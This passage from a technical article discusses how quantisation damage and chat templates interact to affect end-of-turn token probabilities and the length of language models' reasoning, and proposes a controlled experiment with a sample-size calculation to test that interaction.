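Errors in the score of a token that ends a turn or a passage of reasoning matter most when the token's probability is not close to 0 or 1, and a template may change that probability. For example, a chat model might give the end-of-turn marker a probability of 0.99 after a complete answer inside its template, but only 0.30 when it receives the question as plain text. Damage that lowers the marker's score by 0.5 relative to the others would reduce the first probability to 0.984 and the second to 0.21, so it would delay stopping far more often without the template.

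The evidence for this route is indirect. Lian and colleagues found that quantisation lengthened Qwen3-30B's reasoning more on questions the BF16 model answered correctly than on those it got wrong. A model that reaches the answer and then fails to stop would produce this pattern, but so would one that needs more steps to reach it. They didn't measure the closing token's score.

A repetition penalty, a common remedy for long answers, can also favour the template's token for closing the reasoning. The penalty divides the positive score of every token that has already appeared in the prompt or reply by a number r. With r = 1.2, a score of 20 for "wait" falls to 16.7 once the word has appeared. The closing token has usually not appeared yet, so if its score is 18, it stays at 18 and is now higher than the score for "wait".

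This may partly explain why the penalty shortened the reasoning chains of a GPTQ-quantised Qwen3-4B on AIME25, often lowering accuracy. In many templates, however, the same marker ends both the user's turn and the assistant's, so it is in the prompt from the start. The penalty would then make it harder for the model to finish its reply.

### How to test the template directly

None of the studies discussed above gives the same questions to intact and damaged weights both with and without a template. A direct test needs the four-score comparison that measures an interaction, repeated for several kinds of input:

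| Input | What a comparison with the correct template would reveal |
|---|---|
| Start token and question only | Whether the rest of the template matters |
| Correct template without the start token | Whether the first token matters |
| Template from another model family | Whether unfamiliar markers matter |
| Neutral text as long as the template, then the question | Whether any opening text would have the same effect |

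Removing the start token doesn't necessarily remove the attention sink. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads, so the first remaining word or marker would probably become the sink. An intact model might cope well with this, but a quantised one might not, because its rounding or saved cache was fitted to the usual start.

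Testers should compare a full-precision copy of the model, copies quantised to four and three bits by round-to-nearest, and several copies with random noise added to the weights, because a single pattern of errors can push close decisions in either direction. They should record multiple-choice accuracy, written answers, answer length, the probability of the end-of-turn marker and KL divergence on identical replies.

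If an interaction appears, separate repairs can trace its cause:

- Load the opening tokens' cache from the full-precision model. If the interaction disappears, errors at those tokens caused it.
- Quantise again with GPTQ, using the same conversations with and without template markers. A difference between the two copies would point to the calibration text.
- Quantise the output head as well, then restore only the rows for the tokens that end a turn or a passage of reasoning. If answers return to their normal length, errors in those rows were responsible.

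The test also needs many questions. Suppose that in each format, damage changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and that the changes in the two formats are unrelated. With 1,000 questions, the interaction has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the test could easily miss a real effect of 2 points. With 4,000 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the test would detect that effect about 80% of the time.
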